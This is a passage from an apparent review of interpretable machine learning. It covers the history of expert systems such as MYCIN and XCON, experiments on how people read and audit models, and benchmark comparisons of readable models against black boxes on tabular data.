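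The group had assumed that rules good enough to solve cases would also be good enough to teach from, but found they were not. Clancey's main example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He had written an essay about an earlier version of it within months of joining the project. He recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

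The tetracycline rule exists because the antibiotic binds to growing bone and permanently discolours a child's teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN could print the rule in answer to a question, but it contained none of this reasoning, so it could not explain to a student why the rule existed.

A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can judge when to break it. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, the doctor may accept discoloured teeth to save the child's life. Clancey describes another situation that the rules did not cover. People normally caught one form of meningitis by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley, but cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the organism there. A specialist who knew how the infection spread could understand why patients who had never been to the valley were infected.

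The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. One rule looks like a plain list of conditions:

1. the infection is meningitis
2. only circumstantial evidence is available
3. the meningitis is bacterial
4. the patient is over 17
5. the patient is an alcoholic

If all five conditions hold, there is some evidence for two kinds of bacteria. Only the fifth is the medical evidence the rule is about. The first three make the engine settle the general diagnosis before it considers particular bacteria. The fourth prevents questions about alcoholism when the patient is a child. All five have the same form, so a student can't tell which concern disease and which merely control the consultation. Reordering them would keep the rule's logic intact but change the questions the physician gets.

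MYCIN often tried its rules in an order that had no medical basis. If several rules concerned the same goal, the engine tried them in the order in which people had entered them. One consultation moved from neurosurgery to crowded living conditions, alcoholism, hospital infection, inflammation of the throat and ear, and finally burns. A student who imitated this would learn a sequence that no physician had planned. Although all of MYCIN's rules were readable, a reader couldn't learn from them how to approach a new case.

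Clancey also found that the meaning of a concept could drift as the rule base grew. "Significance" first concerned evidence of an infection and later also covered whether a culture was free of contamination. The drift didn't harm MYCIN's answers, because the rules still connected the right facts with the right conclusions, but the name misled readers, as it did with the reversed chess feature.

His evidence comes from a close study of the rules and includes no measurements of how much students learned. Its strength is that anyone can check the examples, for instance by looking in the rule base for the reason behind the tetracycline rule.

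### How NEOMYCIN made the strategy explicit

Clancey and his colleagues then reorganised the rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored the medical facts separately from the strategy for using them. The strategy consisted of meta-rules, or rules about how to use other rules. One of them was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." The builders placed it after a meta-rule about common causes and marked the order as deliberate.

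The meta-rule mentions no disease, so to apply it NEOMYCIN needed a classification of diseases with labels such as "common cause" and "unusual cause". When the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up its unusual causes, found three groups of bacteria, added them to its list of hypotheses and pursued each in turn. A low white blood cell count was relevant to one of these groups. Before asking for the count, the program asked whether the patient was a compromised host, because a "no" would make several narrower questions unnecessary. Physicians often ask the broader question first too.

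A student could now see why one question came before another, and the same strategy could be used to teach about other diseases. But nobody had written down what each condition was for, so the builders had to spend many hours working it out with the people who wrote the original rules. Clancey later pointed out that replacing a general rule of thumb, such as "ask broad questions first", with the exact conditions for using it requires more facts about each case, and that the program may then fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

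Explaining the reasons behind the medical rules was a separate problem. Clancey wrote a program that explained 40 of MYCIN's rules about bacterial meningitis by placing them in a typical course of infection, in which a microbe enters the body, travels to the brain's lining, multiplies and causes symptoms. For example, it explained that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets bacteria reach the lungs. But he did not think that rules should always include such steps, because a doctor usually can't observe them and working through all of them would slow down an ordinary diagnosis. The shortest set of rules for making a decision may therefore do little to help someone understand it.

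### The cost of growth and upkeep

MYCIN's field changed more slowly than that of XCON, also known as R1, which checked and completed customers' orders for computers at Digital Equipment Corporation. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building XCON in 1978. Judith Bachant and McDermott reported that it grew from 777 rules at the start of 1980 to 3,303 in late 1983. Elliot Soloway, Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

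Much of this work was unavoidable, because Digital kept introducing new products and rules about discontinued ones were of little use. But Soloway and his colleagues reported that XCON was also becoming harder to change. As in MYCIN, many rules combined facts about the subject with instructions about what to do next. Digital therefore rewrote the system using a method called RIME, which made the problem-solving steps explicit, much as NEOMYCIN had done for diagnosis.

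XCON was nevertheless a commercial success. Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital estimated in 1989 that the company's configuration systems brought it more than $40 million a year. This is the company's own estimate, but it shows that constant upkeep can be worth paying for if the task is valuable enough.

Expert systems also lack knowledge so ordinary that no specialist would think to mention it. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted this. Its builders could have added a rule against it, but they could not have anticipated every similar mistake.

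Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to write down this general knowledge once, for all programs to use. In 1995 Lenat reported that about 100 person-years of work had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements about them. That is an average of 10,000 statements per person per year, or about 40 per working day.

People can write formal statements quickly, but it is much harder to know when they have written enough. Shapiro could count the positions that his trees got wrong. Cyc cannot be tested this way because nobody has a complete list of everyday situations. The number of statements in Cyc shows how much labour went into it, but does not show how much of common sense it covers.

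Histories like these can show how a rule base fails and how much work it takes to build and maintain. Clancey could point to the exact condition in which MYCIN's strategy was hidden, and Digital could count its rule changes. But the histories can't establish how often such failures occur, because MYCIN, XCON and Cyc are not a representative sample of expert systems. They were unusually large or ambitious, and their builders published detailed accounts. The histories also lack a comparison group, such as a second team that built XCON by another method.

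### Ripple-down rules

The strongest evidence against a permanent bottleneck comes from ripple-down rules, a method that Paul Compton and his colleagues developed in Sydney in the late 1980s. They developed it after working with GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that wrote comments on thyroid tests. Over four years of use, the system's accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%, but its rule base roughly doubled. Compton and Bob Jansen concluded that experts justify a decision to a particular person in a particular situation rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification changes with the situation.

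Ripple-down rules make use of this. Suppose a clinic's program has one rule, which orders an X-ray for any patient with fever and crackles. It orders one for a patient who had an X-ray yesterday, and the doctor disagrees. The program shows her this patient next to the one for whom she wrote the rule, and lists the features that differ. She selects "X-ray in the past two days", and the program attaches an exception to the rule. She only needs to identify what makes this patient different, without stating a general theory of when to order X-rays.

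The engine checks the exception only for patients who satisfy the original rule, so the exception cannot affect anyone else. This avoids the kind of accident in which a new rule caused the clinic to admit every patient with low oxygen. If the list of differences is empty, the two patients form a clash, and the doctor has to define a new feature. The method also reveals missing features, one case at a time, while the system is in use.

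In 2006, Compton and three colleagues published figures from one chemical pathology laboratory, where such systems added comments to test results for the doctors who had ordered them. Over 29 months, the laboratory's pathologists added more than 16,000 rules, and the systems interpreted about six million cases. That is roughly 550 new rules a month, or one for every 375 cases. The pathologists wrote the rules themselves as a small part of their normal work. The MYCIN group had largely failed to achieve this with its editing programs. Some of Compton's co-authors worked for the company that sold the software, but the figures come from routine use, not a demonstration.

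The number of rules shows that specialists were willing and able to keep adding them. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a pathologist can correct only the errors that somebody notices, and it doesn't show that anyone could understand the whole rule base. A person can follow the few rules that apply to one patient, but a general principle may be spread across many exceptions, and the same exception may appear in several places because each correction is local.

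The laboratories also offered favourable conditions. Their instruments already turned blood samples into named measurements, whereas for a photograph or a sound recording, someone would first have to supply the features that appear in the list of differences. Pathologists were also already reading the reports, so a correction took them little extra time.

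## Experiments on people reading such models

Shapiro graded the readability of his own trees, and Clancey did not measure what GUIDON's students learned from MYCIN's rules. Other researchers have run controlled experiments, randomly assigning people to different versions of a model and measuring what each group can do with it. The most common task is to predict the model's output, which tests whether people can simulate the model in Lipton's sense. Another is to notice when the output is wrong. People who are good at predicting a model can still be bad at catching its mistakes, which matters in a clinic, where staff have to decide whether to follow the model.

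### Two features or eight, shown or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but some people had a model with two features and others had one with eight. In both groups, about half saw the model's formula, and the rest saw only the predicted price.

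The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet came to $840,000. The eight-feature formula kept these numbers and added terms for six more features, such as the maintenance fee. The two models were about equally accurate, and after rounding they gave the same price for nearly every apartment in the test.

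Participants practiced on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. The published test statistics imply that they led the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread between participants.

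Yet they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants' own estimates. People with any of the models still did better than a group with none. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula also reported more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

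To test whether people caught mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. A careful reader should estimate a much lower price, since a third bathroom adds little to such a small home. But in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not.

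| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 998 | closer to the wrong price by 0.19 standard deviations |
| Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 598 | closer by 0.34 |
| Own estimate before seeing any model | 802 | no clear difference |
| No guessing of the model's output, no warning | 397 | closer by 0.37 |
| The same, with a warning about the layout | 403 | no clear difference |

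Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect two causes. A visible formula gives people more numbers to look at, so they may overlook an odd layout. People who have just worked out a high price from the formula may also stay near that price in their own estimate. Those without the formula wrongly assumed the model would account for the odd layout, so they expected it to predict a lower price and had that lower number in front of them when they made their own estimate.

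In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still did worse. A red message pointing out the unusual layout removed the disadvantage, which supports the explanation based on attention. The result also suggests simple remedies, such as warning people about unusual cases or asking for their own judgement before they see the model. The researchers also suggest hiding the formula until the user requests it.

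The formula did help the researchers. It showed them that each bathroom adds $350,000 however small the apartment is, and they note that designing the trap would have been much harder with a black box. The participants were laypeople judging one case after another, which is a different task from an expert searching a readable model for bad cases in advance, and the experiments didn't test the expert's task. The experiments also used a single type of model, and people with the two-feature version could see six facts that it ignored, which may have made it look crude.

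Detailed explanations may have a similar drawback for doctors. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues. They found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

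In the first two apartment experiments, participants who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. This may have been because the formula was long or because it gave the total number of rooms a negative weight. Lage and colleagues tested several kinds of complexity separately in an experiment on rule sets. They wrote the rules by hand about imaginary aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The rules recommended meals in one setting and medicines in the other.

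Each question gave a set of rules and a few facts about an alien. Participants had to predict the recommendation, check one that the researchers supplied, or say whether the answer would change if one fact were different. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
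| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts spelled out where they occur instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| Each condition repeated once more | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both settings. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. A new concept is a named combination of facts. For example, a rule set might define "unwell" as "coughing or feverish" and use "unwell" in later lines. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine.

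People were also faster when each line spelled out "coughing or feverish" than when the rules defined a name for it. Lage and colleagues had expected the reverse. This seems to be only weak evidence against Shapiro's method, in which each small tree becomes a named feature for the tree above it. Every question in the experiment concerned a different alien, so readers had no time to get used to a concept, whereas chess players reading Shapiro's trees have known terms like "skewer" for years.

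None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because they excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. The type of question mattered more, with the odds of a correct answer between 31% and 82% lower when people had to say whether a changed fact would alter the answer than when they had to predict the recommendation. Someone who wants to contest a decision has to answer this kind of question, such as whether the result would have been different without the fever.

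In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to predict the outputs of models that researchers usually consider readable, and to answer "what if" questions about them. Accuracy on both tasks fell as the number of operations needed to run the model by hand rose. This gives some experimental support to Lipton's warning that no type of model is inherently readable.

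The ranking of the different kinds of complexity has held up in repeated tests. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier paper in the same line of work, reported that extra lines and new concepts slowed people more than repetition did. In the later experiments, 21 effects were significant in at least one of the two settings. Of these, 19 had the same clear direction in both settings, and the other two were inconclusive in one setting.

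### Tables, trees and common misreadings

A builder also has to choose the form of the reasoning layer. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared several forms on a credit-scoring task. One was the decision table, which lists combinations of feature values with the decision for each, so a reader only needs to find the entry that fits the case. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that the participants answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence with tables than with the other formats. Most participants also voted tables the easiest to use. Full tables grow quickly with the number of features, so this advantage may not extend to larger models.

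Other comparisons do not consistently favor one format. Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. In a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, participants rated trees as more understandable than rules, but the ratings do not show whether they could use the trees correctly.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested people's understanding more directly by comparing decision lists, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, with decision sets, in which each rule applies independently. When describing in writing which cases belonged to a class, people who read decision sets were three times as accurate as those who read decision lists, and their descriptions were shorter. The difference makes sense because "otherwise, if the patient has crackles" on the third line of a list also means that the first two conditions don't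 hold, and the reader has to remember both.

People can also follow every step of a model and still draw a wrong conclusion about it. One example, which Sokol and Vogt take from an experiment by Bell and colleagues, is the belief that a tree's first question uses the most important feature. In Shapiro's top tree for the chess ending with a pawn on a7, however, the second question settles about twice as many positions as the first. ID3 chooses the first question by evaluating each feature separately, so a feature that matters mainly in combination with others may appear only further down.

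Readers can make a similar mistake with weighted sums. In the apartment formula, 750 square feet add $750,000 to the price, more than twice as much as one bathroom. But a reader may think bathrooms matter far more, because a bathroom has a weight of 350,000 and a square foot only 1,000. In the eight-feature version, the total number of rooms had a negative weight to offset its overlap with the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought some participants might have mistaken this weight for an error. Like the weight of vaccination in Lipton's model of flu risk, it makes sense only together with the other features.

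### When learned rules teach people and when they harm

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a stricter test of a readable model in 1988. Under his "ultra-strong" criterion, a learning program must teach people what it has learned, and they must then perform better than people who studied only the data it learned from. This test would have suited MYCIN's rules as teaching material.

Muggleton and colleagues turned the criterion into an experiment. They define the comprehensibility of a program as the average score people get on questions about it after studying it briefly, much as schools test reading. One of their examples consists of these rules and facts:

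- p(X, Y) holds if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y) hold for some Z
- p1(X, Y) holds if X is the father of Y
- p1(X, Y) holds if X is the mother of Y
- John is the father of Mary, and Mary is the mother of Harry

Suppose a program concludes that p(John, Harry) holds because p1(John, Mary) and p1(Mary, Harry) both hold. Most readers would find this easier to follow if the program called p "grandparent" and p1 "parent". Wentworth had argued that such names don't affect the calculation. Muggleton and colleagues had already studied how they affect readers, and found that comprehension depended both on a program's complexity and on whether it contained anonymous names like p1.

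A second experiment used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Participants who studied only the examples could not work out the relation connecting them, but those who received Metagol's definition of it applied it correctly. Some ideas, then, are hard for people to discover but easy to use once written down. The result is good evidence that learned rules can convey knowledge. Because the definition was correct, however, the experiment did not test whether readers would have noticed a wrong one.

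Learned rules can also leave people worse off. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured this with the difference

effect = (accuracy after studying examples with an explanation) − (accuracy after studying examples alone)

and called an explanation harmful if the difference was negative. They taught people to play noughts and crosses and a disguised version of it called the Island Game. In the Island Game, players win by occupying three territories on the same island or three with the same resource. These winning groups correspond to the lines in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides the resemblance, so few people would arrive already knowing how to play.

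Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied correct answers in a short training phase, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the same positions. One group also received explanations based on rules that a program had learned. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you win on your next turn.

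The researchers had supplied the pair to the program as a ready-made feature, like the features in the chess classifiers. An earlier program without this feature had to express the same strategy in terms of the opponent's possible replies. A person applying that version has to imagine possible boards, whereas they can count pairs by looking at just the current one.

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it stays within two limits, which together form a "cognitive window". One limit concerns learning. They model a learner as someone who searches through possible rule sets, and the number of these is

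mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of rules, m the number of templates for a rule, j the largest number of conditions in a template, and p the number of names that can fill it. Their program had four templates with two conditions each. With five names, say, there are 500 possible rule sets of one rule, 250,000 of two rules, and about 3 × 10¹³ of five. If the number is too large for a group of people, the theory predicts that the explanation will harm them.

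The other limit is on the effort of applying the rule, which the researchers estimate by counting the symbols a person has to process. A board of nine squares counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. If applying a learned rule takes as much effort as working out the move from the basic rules of the game, the explanation should bring no benefit.

The trials supported the general idea. People who received explanations within the window did significantly better than those who learned by themselves, while those who received explanations outside it did significantly worse. But the limit on learning differs between groups of people and can't be predicted from the theory. The researchers treated a rule as too complex if participants couldn't recall it in full, so a builder would have to test a rule on readers to know whether it was safe to teach.

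The order of teaching can matter too. Ai and Langer (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that for one pair of tasks, people understood more if they learned a particular one first. In one case, explanations for an earlier task also helped people with a later one. These results don't show how common such effects are.

Later researchers had language models write the explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that such explanations are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing the next example to study. People may therefore fail to learn a rule even when it is written in fluent English.

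### Checking a formal specification

Anyone who audits a readable model before use has to judge whether its rules, taken together, will have the intended effect. Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann tested whether people can do this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)* (2023), using signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a system must do and by when. Their 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, read specifications for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid and judged whether each would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task.

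Participants were right only 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the specifications, so they did better on those that worked than on those that did not. Familiarity with formal methods affected the results, but participants who had it were often overconfident, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A specification can be readable and still fail. For example, one might require the agent to stay two squares away from every opponent and to reach the flag within 50 steps. Both requirements are clear, but neither requires the agent to bring the flag back. To notice this, a reader has to think about behaviour that the specification leaves out, whereas predicting a single output only requires applying the text as written. Clancey encountered the same difficulty with MYCIN's rules.

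The result suggests that people may struggle to audit symbolic world models, which would be vastly larger than a specification for a grid game. However, the participants judged the specifications only by reading them. Engineers who use such languages can also run simulations or have a program search for counterexamples, and the experiment does not show how well people would do with that help.

### Asking users which features they understand

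All these experiments used features that were easy to name, such as bathrooms, pairs and coughs. For the child-welfare screeners who worked with Zytek and colleagues, the features were the main obstacle. This evidence is stronger than the online experiments in one respect, because the screeners were the model's intended users. But Zytek and colleagues describe what confused the screeners without reporting how much better they would have done with other features.

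One response is to measure how well people understand each feature before choosing which ones to include. The Feature Understandability Scale is a questionnaire for this purpose, in which people rate eight or nine statements about a feature on a five-point scale. The statements cover how people think the feature relates to the outcome and whether they understand the feature and how it is measured. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, applied the scale to two public datasets, one about customers who may leave a phone company and one about predicting from medical measurements whether somebody smokes.

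Rossberg and colleagues collected 163 responses and kept 54, after removing incomplete surveys and people who answered in under three minutes. That left about 13 or 14 ratings per feature. Each feature received a difficulty score from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). In the medical data, age was the easiest, at 1.88. "Hearing (left)" was the hardest, at 3.38, even though the words are familiar. The researchers suspect that people didn't know how the dataset recorded hearing.

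The researchers then selected the ten features that were most useful for prediction and kept the five easiest. They compared models trained on these with models trained on the five most useful features, regardless of difficulty. They used both decision trees and random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Choosing easier features lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and raised it by 0.2 points in the fourth. The average difficulty fell by 0.30 to 0.36 points. For smoking, the method replaced two liver enzymes and a blood fat with waist size, blood sugar and another blood fat, LDL cholesterol.

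The accuracy results suggest that builders can sometimes make the features easier to understand with little loss of accuracy, but the evidence on understanding is limited. People rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. The respondents weren't necessarily phone company staff or doctors, and their ratings of the same feature varied widely. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested with users whether the new explanations are clearer.

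Some of the explanations have obvious problems. The phone data recorded a customer's contract as one of three types, and the researchers turned these into separate yes/no features before training. One explanation therefore cites a contract that is "not Month-to-month" instead of naming the two-year contract. Another, from a model with the original features, cites a "tenure of 6487.79" without a unit.

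## Accuracy comparisons with end-to-end learning

Rossberg and colleagues lost little accuracy by choosing easier features. Rudin calls it a myth that a builder must lose accuracy by using expert-defined features and a readable reasoning layer at all. Rudin and colleagues later wrote that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability once one considers the whole process of turning data into knowledge.

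They argue that a readable model may end up more accurate because it makes mistakes in the data and features easier to notice. A benchmark trains each algorithm once on a fixed dataset, but in a real project the builder studies the model, corrects a wrong entry or a badly chosen feature, and trains again. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets written in free text and accounting records of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Correcting the data and revising the features brought significant improvements, and the most accurate models were short ones with meaningful features. This is a participant's account of one project, and she mentions no second team that tried the same with a black box.

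Rudin and colleagues also qualify the claim. They accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy and that neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text. For these kinds of data, they recommend neural networks with a more interpretable design rather than rules based on expert-defined features.

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Sutton (2019), who describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge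 of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other shapes. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", because computation keeps getting cheaper and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that make it harder to use the extra computation.

Developers train the leading general-purpose AI systems of 2026 on raw text, images and sound, without expert-defined features. Even among models for tabular data, pretrained neural networks hold the top ten places on the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

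Sutton and Rudin mostly have different problems in mind. A Go program can generate more data by playing itself, and recordings of speech are plentiful, but a hospital can't get data on more patients by adding computing power. Turgeman and Tirer's formula showed that small feature sets have their advantage when data are scarce. Sutton's examples are also all successes chosen in hindsight, and he gives no figures.

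### Three sources of a gap

When a readable model predicts worse than an end-to-end system, the cause may be missing features, a restricted reasoning layer or less tuning. Tuning means trying many settings of a learning algorithm and keeping the best. If E stands for an error rate, the gap splits into three parts:

E(built) − E(raw) = [E(features) − E(raw)] + [E(readable) − E(features)] + [E(built) − E(readable)]

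Suppose that an end-to-end system has an error of 10%, the best model of any kind on the expert-defined features has 14%, the best readable model on those features has 15%, and the readable model somebody actually built has 17%. The built model is then 7 points worse than the end-to-end system, of which 4 come from missing features, 1 from the readable reasoning layer and 2 from too little tuning. A builder with these numbers should look for new features before giving up the readable form. With little data, the best model on the expert-defined features can have a lower error than the end-to-end system, which may not have learned to use the raw input well.

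A comparison can measure the effect of one part only if it holds the other two fixed. Researchers can measure the effect of the reasoning layer by training a readable and an unreadable model on the same table, with equal effort on tuning. To measure the effect of the features, they can train the same kind of model with and without an extra input.

### Tables whose columns already have meaning

In tabular data, someone has already chosen and named the columns, and every model in a comparison starts from the same columns. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's early finding that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

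*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the broadest recent comparison of readable models, covers 16 methods on 216 datasets, 137 that require predicting a number and 79 that require a yes/no answer. The Explainable Boosting Machine had the best average rank in both groups, by a clear margin. It is an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees, each using one feature, and adds a few terms for pairs of features. Ordinary decision trees did slightly better than trees from an algorithm that searches for the best small tree, but they were much larger.

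The benchmark contains no black box and compares models by rank, so it helps with choosing a readable model but can't show how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box. It mentions a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues on 20 datasets. Black boxes were the most accurate on 14 of them, but the best additive models were close behind.

*TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that ranks EBMs and black boxes on the same leaderboard. The most relevant black boxes here are boosted trees and pretrained table models. Boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, add up the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones and may combine many features. Pretrained table models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. They use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels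 of the other rows, without further training.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a 400-point lead means winning 10 times out of 11, and that a random forest with default settings is rated exactly 1,000. The table shows ratings from Cheng and colleagues' 2026 copy of the leaderboard, which covers 51 datasets. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models.

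| Model | Default settings | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained network) | 1,859 | not listed |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,184 | 1,411 |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 |
| Linear model | 861 | 988 |

With default settings, the additive model and LightGBM are level. After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM leads by 157 points and would be expected to win on about 71% of datasets. So a study that compares an EBM with an untuned black box will find no trade-off, because it has left out most of what the black box can do. Tuning and ensembling together raise LightGBM by 227 points and the EBM by only 62. (Averaging also makes an additive model harder to read. Tuned but without the ensemble, the EBM has a rating of 1,220.)

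Elo reflects how often a model wins, but not by how much. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports the size of the differences on 24 real datasets using AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, a difference few users would notice. The paper's own models, which it limits to a smaller size, trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 on average.

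This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on how readable the model has to be. A person can inspect each curve of an EBM but can't calculate its output by hand, as they could with a points table. Rudin and colleagues concede that a model small enough to calculate by hand loses more accuracy.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) comes closest to isolating the reasoning layer, because it compared an EBM with several black boxes that predicted heart disease from the same survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432 and TabICL, a pretrained table model, 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM was within that margin of every black box. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to produce predictions for the 88,413 people in the test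 set, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

On other tables, pretrained networks have had a larger advantage. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets and found average scores of 0.854 and 0.828, respectively. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on a diabetes table (0.842 to 0.828) but worse on two tables of intensive-care patients (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792). Much of the evidence about such networks also comes from their developers. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's makers, ranks a variant of the model first. The leaderboard in Cheng and colleagues' report does not list that variant and ranks three other networks above TabPFN-3.5.

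The gap between the readable models and the best methods has widened since the benchmark began. For each model, TabArena also reports the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces that model's error, averaged over datasets. This figure rose from 14.4% in 2025 to 20.6% in 2026 for the tuned and ensembled EBM, and from 8.3% to 17.1% for LightGBM. If a model has an AUC of 0.90, and so an error of 0.10, cutting the error by 20.6% would raise the AUC to about 0.92. The new networks' progress is the kind that Sutton describes, although they still start from columns that people defined.

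Using a black box to improve a readable model may close part of the gap again. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use TabPFN to choose which features an additive model should combine. They fit TabPFN to the table, hide various features to find the combinations that change its predictions, and add the combinations that matter in the most cases to an EBM as extra curves. On small regression datasets, the average rank among six models was 1.63 for TabPFN, 2.26 for this EBM and 3.30 for XGBoost. One of the researchers, Rich Caruana, helped to develop EBMs. The method can combine three features at once, and such a curve is much harder to draw and read than one for a single feature.

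All these comparisons use only the columns already in the dataset. They can measure the accuracy lost by restricting the reasoning layer or by tuning less, but not the accuracy lost because features are missing.

### The rule list that matched COMPAS

Around 2018, supporters of readable models often cited the CORELS rule list, which uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. On tabular data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in 2018. Their formula, which used only age and the number of prior convictions, was right for about 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

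The company that sells COMPAS replied that its risk scale uses only a few of the more than 130 answers on the form, and that the rest are for assessing needs such as addiction treatment. If so, Rudin's argument about typing errors is much weaker. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica, which had assembled the data, had applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly to people who were arrested again. By his count, this error raised the share of repeat offenders from 36% to 45%. Michelle Bao and colleagues argued in 2021 that such datasets make poor benchmarks because, among other problems, they record arrests rather than crimes, so a model may partly be predicting where the police make arrests.

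Rudin's essay explains that experts designed COMPAS from surveys and that no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it. Judging by its documentation, she thinks it would be interpretable if the company published the formula. The comparison is therefore between a short public rule list and a longer secret formula, both based on features that people defined. It is good evidence that Florida's courts gained little or no accuracy from the secrecy. Its most important limitation as evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is that it does not test end-to-end learning.

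Rudin also reports that interpretable methods predict repeat offences about as accurately as standard machine-learning methods. That evidence is more relevant, though again every model used the same kinds of records.

### Stockfish replaces its handwritten evaluation

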